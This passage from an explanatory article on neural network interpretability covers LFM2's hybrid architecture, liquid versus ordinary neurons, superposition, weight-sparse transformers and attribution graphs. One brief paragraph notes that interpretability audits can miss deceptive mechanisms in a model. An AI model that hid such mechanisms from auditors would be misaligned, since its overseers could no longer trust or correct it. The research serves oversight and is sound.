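This limit helps an inspector check whether an answer in LFM2-1.2B depends on an earlier passage. The inspector could block all attention from later tokens to that passage and to the 20 tokens after it, since the convolutions may have carried information from the passage into those tokens. No information from the passage could then reach any token beyond those 20. Mamba has no such limit, because its recurrent state can carry traces of the passage indefinitely. Neither do the hybrids that Kale and colleagues studied,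 in which the recurrent layers after the last attention layer could still look up a distant fact. In LFM2, any convolution layers after the last attention layer can draw only on nearby positions.

LFM2's advantage over a transformer is smaller: it only has fewer attention heads to search. LFM2-1.2B has 192 heads across its six attention layers, while a transformer with 16 such layers would have 512. But a passage is easier to cut off in a transformer, because all information that moves between tokens goes through attention, so an inspector doesn't have to account for the tokens just after the passage.

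LFM3 makes this kind of test harder because information can now travel up to 1,353 tokens through convolutions and sliding windows. A researcher would have to block nearly 70 times as many tokens after the passage, or cut the sliding-window connections as well. LFM3 also changes how attention encodes position, which may help. Transformers often encode position by rotating the vectors that attention compares, so that match scores depend on distance. In LFM3's global layers, Liquid AI leaves half of each head unrotated, and that half matches tokens by content at any distance. A researcher could calculate the two halves of a score separately to see how much of a long-range match came from content alone.

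Liquid neurons' inventors claimed a different advantage, which came from needing only a few, richer neurons. A liquid neuron has no fixed reach, because its memory of an input fades without reaching zero. The calculation for LFM2 is possible only because Liquid AI replaced the recurrent state with convolutions that have a hard cut-off.

The limit also shows only which routes information can take, not what it means. If an inspector found that one attention head in LFM2 had copied something from 5,000 tokens earlier, they would still have to explain why the query matched that token, what the head copied, and what the feed-forward blocks did with it. Zeng and colleagues' results suggest that part of the explanation lies in the layers that built the query. LFM2's convolutions could help build it when the key word of a question is no more than 20 tokens from the answer. If the word is further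 away, an earlier attention layer would first have to move its information closer. Researchers could test this by copying the convolution outputs between two prompts that ask about different keys, as Zeng and colleagues did with Qwen's recurrent layers.

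## Does architecture or small size make a network readable?

People could read the 19-neuron driving controller either because it used liquid neurons or because it had few neurons, few connections and one simple task. In MIT CSAIL's announcement, Hasani mentioned both the new mathematics inside each neuron and the sparse wiring. François Chollet, an AI researcher at Google, credited the simplicity of very small models in the same announcement. If liquid neurons are the reason, liquid networks should be easier to read than other networks of the same size. If the reason is small size or sparse wiring, a network of ordinary neurons that is just as small or sparse should be equally readable.

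### Liquid and ordinary neurons at equal size

Wang and colleagues come closest to testing this, because they gave every network a similar number of cells. The table shows the length of the networks' decision-tree descriptions in a simulated lane-following task. Lower numbers are better, and they cite an earlier study in which people spent longer on bigger explanations and liked them less.

| Network | Cases per neuron | Conditions per case | Concepts |
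|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 3.88 | 1.94 | 1.75 |
| NCP (liquid) | 4.12 | 2.00 | 1.88 |
| LSTM | 4.25 | 2.06 | 2.38 |
| ODE-RNN | 5.25 | 2.24 | 2.75 |
| Fully connected | 4.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| CfC (liquid) | 5.50 | 2.43 | 3.00 |

Of the two liquid designs, the NCP is near the top and the CfC is last in every column. The paper doesn't report how much results varied between training runs for this task, so the small gaps may mean nothing, but the CfC's result is hard to explain if liquid dynamics make neurons readable. In the running task, the NCP had a clear lead, with 3.94 cases per neuron against 5.62 to 6.00 for the others. Its sparse wiring is a likelier reason than its liquid dynamics, given Farsang and colleagues' results with ordinary neurons.

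### The cost of reading every connection

Suppose an engineer works without a break and needs one minute to understand each connection. The driving controller's 253 synapses would take about four hours. The whole driving system, with its 80,485 parameters, would take 56 days. A language model with 1.2 billion weights, about the size of LFM2-1.2B, would take about 2,300 years.

Software can divide up the work, so time alone doesn't make a large network unreadable. But the estimate also depends on each connection having a meaning that somebody could write down in a minute, which is usually false in large, densely connected networks.

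### Superposition

According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents many more features than there are numbers (dimensions) in its internal vectors. It can do this by giving each feature a direction that overlaps only slightly with the others.

Suppose two neurons represent three features with the evenly spaced directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron's value is −0.5 whether only the second feature is active or only the third, so someone who watches that neuron alone can't tell which it is. The network can distinguish them by taking the dot product of both neurons' values with each direction. The active feature then scores 1 and the others score −0.5, which a ReLU turns into zero. If the first two features are active together, each scores only 0.5, but this interference does little harm as long as features are rarely active at the same time.

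Reading such a network neuron by neuron fails because each neuron takes part in several features and each feature involves several neurons. The example doesn't depend on attention, so recurrent and state-space models could store features in the same way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, lists superposition in recurrent states as an open question. The Fudan team's comparison of Mamba and Pythia is consistent with such superposition, since many features matched across the two models but individual neurons hardly did.

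Barez and colleagues also stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Neurons can respond to unrelated things even when a network has enough neurons for all its features. Single neurons can still be useful for interpretation. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that a transformer's feed-forward neurons describe its computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do.

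### More neurons, but fewer at a time

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) found in *Sparse Transformer* that the smallest language models had the least clear neurons, so a low neuron count did not make these networks readable. They trained 35 five-layer transformers on simple children's stories, varying the number of neurons in each feed-forward block and how many could be active at once. In their main sparse model, only the eight most active of the 8,192 neurons in each block pass on a signal for any given token.

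A language model wrote a description of each neuron from the texts that activated it most, then used only that description to predict whether the neuron would respond to new texts. The readability score is the accuracy of these predictions. The table gives the average score over 100 neurons, where guessing would score 0.5.

| Neurons per block | Limit on active neurons | Accuracy of descriptions |
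|---|---|---|
| 256 | none | 0.565 |
| 1,024 | none | 0.605 |
| 8,192 | none | 0.667 |
| 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

The smallest network was the hardest to read. Adding neurons helped a little, and limiting how many were active helped much more. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons to predict text as well as the 1,024-neuron model.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained a dense block to imitate one of the sparse blocks. Each dense neuron mixed about 150 sparse neurons. This is unusually direct evidence of superposition, because the researchers knew which neurons the dense block was compressing.

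The driving controller's small size therefore probably helped only because its task was small too. The controller outputs a single number, and one pattern accounts for 92% of its activity. A language model with 19 neurons would have to use each one for a huge number of things. The GRUs that Csordás and colleagues trained to repeat sequences are a milder example, since the standard tools failed on the smallest ones.

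The neurons in the sparse transformer also work together in ways a person can follow. For a story in which hungry Jack looks for something to eat, 11 neurons were enough to give the word "eat" 95% of its normal probability. Some responded to phrases such as "looking for something to", one group tracked hunger, and later ones promoted verbs. Forcing a hunger neuron to a strongly negative value made "eat" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely. For 14 of 15 other prompts, at most 50 neurons were enough to reach the same 95% threshold.

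### Transformers with few connections

Limiting connections is closer to what the NCP's designers did. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, using transformers trained on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, starting with a dense network and gradually tightening the limit. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was left. They limited activations much less severely, keeping about a quarter at each point.

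They tested the models on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could still do it when everything else was replaced with its average activity. They measured a circuit's size by counting its connections. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. Deleting only the circuit from the full model badly damaged its performance, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

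The circuit for closing strings has nine connections. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string. The circuit's main components have only 41 connections to the whole network, so an engineer could plausibly have traced the circuit without knowing the task in advance.

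A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the whole text and compares the average with a threshold. Gao and colleagues realised that a long enough list would dilute the average, and the full model did close long nested lists with one bracket instead of two. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. This meets a demanding standard of interpretability, because understanding the mechanism let the researchers predict a failure nobody had observed.

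The team also separated the effects of size and sparsity, and found that the models' readability did not come from small total size. When they made a model wider without adding nonzero weights, it became both more capable and easier to interpret. The wider model had more neurons, but each neuron had fewer connections.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as equally capable dense ones, and the team could not scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the best dense ones. In a separate post, *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao wrote that having to train a new, interpretable model is a downside, but that the team accepts it because the circuits are so clean. Liquid AI's search would have rejected a design this slow, because it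 was looking for models that run well on a phone.

### How well the result has held up

Small circuits are useful only if the full model relies on them. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work on three English tasks. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of them, but their advantage was weaker and less consistent on the third. The search could also find circuits for behaviour the model had never learned. In one test, a circuit of about 30 components produced "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one with more than 95% accuracy. Choosing between "he" and "she" took about ten components.

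Some circuits also used shortcuts that the full model didn't. Drori searched for circuits that choose "him" or "her" in sentences about a man and a woman. Many of them failed completely when both people had the same gender, although the full model was right 81% of the time. Drori blames the search rather than sparse training. The search replaced unused components with zeros, which gave smaller circuits than the averages Gao and colleagues used. Drori suspects that this made the circuits less faithful, which may partly explain the failures.

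In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) examined individual weights rather than circuits. They removed a weight, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a rule for when the weight matters. They then put the weight back only where the rule applied. The rule passed if this restored most of the lost performance on new text and putting the weight back everywhere else did not.

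About 15% of the nonzero weights in the OpenAI model passed reliably. In a pair of models with the same architecture, the rate was 9.6% for the sparse one and 1.5% for the dense one. It was 0.4% for Pythia-70M, an ordinary dense transformer. Sparse training therefore makes weights easier to read, but most of the nonzero weights still have no short description that works. Even a rule that passes describes only when a weight matters, not what it does.

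Removing connections after training may not make a network easier to read. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed 70% or 90% of the weights from image transformers and then trained the models further to recover accuracy. The circuits for recognising a class of object had three to nine times fewer weights, but only because the whole network had fewer, and they used slightly more components than before. The original circuits already used about 11,000 of the model's 74,160 components (15%), so none of the circuits was easy for a person to read.

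Zhang's result is a reason to be careful about measuring circuit size by counting connections, as Gao and colleagues did. Drori counted components instead and still usually found smaller circuits in sparse models, so Gao's result doesn't come only from the choice of measure. The timing and degree of sparsity probably matter too. Gao's models learned under a limit far stricter than 90% sparsity, whereas Zhang's had already learned dense solutions before they were made sparse. The NCP's timing was similar to that of Gao's models, because its designers fixed the sparse wiring before training.

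### Attribution graphs for dense transformers

Most large transformers are dense, so researchers have looked for ways to explain them without retraining them. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced Anthropic's approach, the attribution graph. The first step is to replace the model's feed-forward blocks with a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that learns to reproduce the blocks' outputs from their inputs. The transcoder uses features, only a few of which are active at once, and each feature can contribute to its own layer and to later ones.

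For a given prompt, the software then fixes the attention weights and the scaling of the vectors at the values they had in the original run. With these fixed, the influence of one feature on another is a simple product:

influence = strength of the first feature × how well its output matches what the second one detects

If the first feature has a strength of 2 and the match is 0.3, it adds 0.6 to the second. Researchers draw an arrow for each large influence to make a graph that runs from the prompt's words, through the features, to the model's answer. They can then suppress a feature in the original model to check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

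In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial transformer. They said the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That success rate is modest, and the researchers chose the prompts, but Liquid AI has given no such figure for its own models.

The original graphs also treated the attention weights as given, so they could show that information moved from one word to another but not why the model attended to that word. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to explain attention patterns through pairs of features. Gao and colleagues consider this progress but say the resulting explanations of attention are usually still complicated.

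Work in 2026 has raised a more basic doubt about whether the replacement computes its answers the same way the model does. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) describes a small logical network whose true mechanism the researchers knew. The transcoder could turn a chain of several steps into a sum of one-step links, so that a chain from A to B to C might appear as separate links from A to B and from A to C. The graph would then predict the right answer but hide the intermediate step.

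In a related test, Korznikov and colleagues trained an ordinary single-layer transcoder and a sparse autoencoder on a block of their sparse transformer. They knew the block's real neurons and gave both tools the correct number of features. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the transcoder's features scored 0.71 against the true output directions and the autoencoder's scored 0.47. The transcoder did clearly better, but even under these favourable conditions it recovered the neurons only approximately.

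These errors matter most when an auditor finds nothing. Barez and colleagues point out that failing to find a deceptive mechanism in a replacement model doesn't show that the original lacks one. They also note that circuits found by current methods typically explain 60% to 80% of the variation in a behaviour, and that the most detailed methods need too much compute to run on the largest models.

### Which tools work on other architectures

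Transformers have the most developed interpretability tools. Barez and colleagues say researchers developed most of the methods in their survey for transformers and have adapted some to Mamba and RWKV "with varying success". Nagaraj and colleagues expect circuit analysis and steering to transfer to state-space models with high fidelity, but they base this on their feature comparison, which is weak evidence. The experiments on Mamba give better support, though researchers often had to adapt the tools first.

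Interpreting hybrids requires methods for both kinds of layer. This is possible at a useful scale, since Zeng and colleagues ran their interventions on Qwen3.5 models with up to 27 billion parameters, slightly more than the largest LFM. The survey's discussion of other architectures covers recurrent models, image networks, diffusion models and mixtures of experts, but not models like LFM2 that combine attention with gated short convolutions.

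LFM2's design does not rule out an attribution graph. More than two thirds of the weights in LFM2-1.2B are in feed-forward blocks, which transcoders replace. A researcher could record the convolution gates B and C for a prompt and hold them fixed. The convolution blocks would then be linear, just as attention is when the attention weights are fixed. The graph would not explain why the gates had those values, much as the first attribution graphs did not explain why attention heads attended to particular positions. LFM2's weights are public, so an experiment could settle whether such a graph would be simpler than a transformer's.

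The larger LFMs would be harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues explain that in a mixture of experts, changing an internal value can also change which experts the later layers select. A researcher then has trouble separating the direct effect of the change from the effect of the new experts. Each mixture layer in LFM2-8B-A1B selects four of its 32 experts for each token, which allows 35,960 combinations.

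### Joining many small networks

The best case for liquid networks at scale relies on combining many small networks instead of building one large one. In 2021, Zewe reported that the MIT group wanted to use NCPs as parts of larger systems, and that thousands or millions of networks together might handle more complicated tasks. If each network had one small job, as the driving controller does, it might have little need for superposition. Networks that don't depend on one another could also run at the same time, which would ease the step-by-step limit that Hasani describes for large liquid networks.

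The research on sparse transformers gives this proposal some support. A thousand networks like the driving controller would have 19,000 neurons and 253,000 internal synapses, roughly one in 1,400 of the possible connections among them. That is about as sparse as the sparsest OpenAI models. But the research supports only dividing a large network into sparse, specialised parts, and it would apply equally to parts made of ordinary neurons.

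At a minute per synapse, reading all thousand networks would take about 176 days, and reading a million networks would take 481 years. An engineer would also have to understand how the networks affect one another. With at most one link in each direction between each pair, a thousand networks could have 999,000 links. An engineer could manage this only if most pairs had no link and the remaining links carried quantities with known meanings, such as speed or distance. Nothing in training favors such quantities unless the designers require them.

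A more modest version is to put one small, readable controller inside a larger system, as the MIT group did with the car and the drones. Every steering command has to pass through the controller, so it is a natural place to monitor the car or limit what it can do.

If the convolutional network already produces a feature that means "steer left", the controller's 19 neurons may do little more than pass it on, and reading them would reveal almost nothing about why the car turned. An engineer could check this by predicting the steering command directly from the 32 image features with a simple linear formula. If the formula did nearly as well as the controller, most of the decision would be happening in the convolutional network, which nobody has read neuron by neuron. The designers could also train the convolutional network to output named quantities, such as road curvature and the car's distance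 from the lane centre. A person could then understand the controller's inputs, as with the rover that Hasani and colleagues taught to park.
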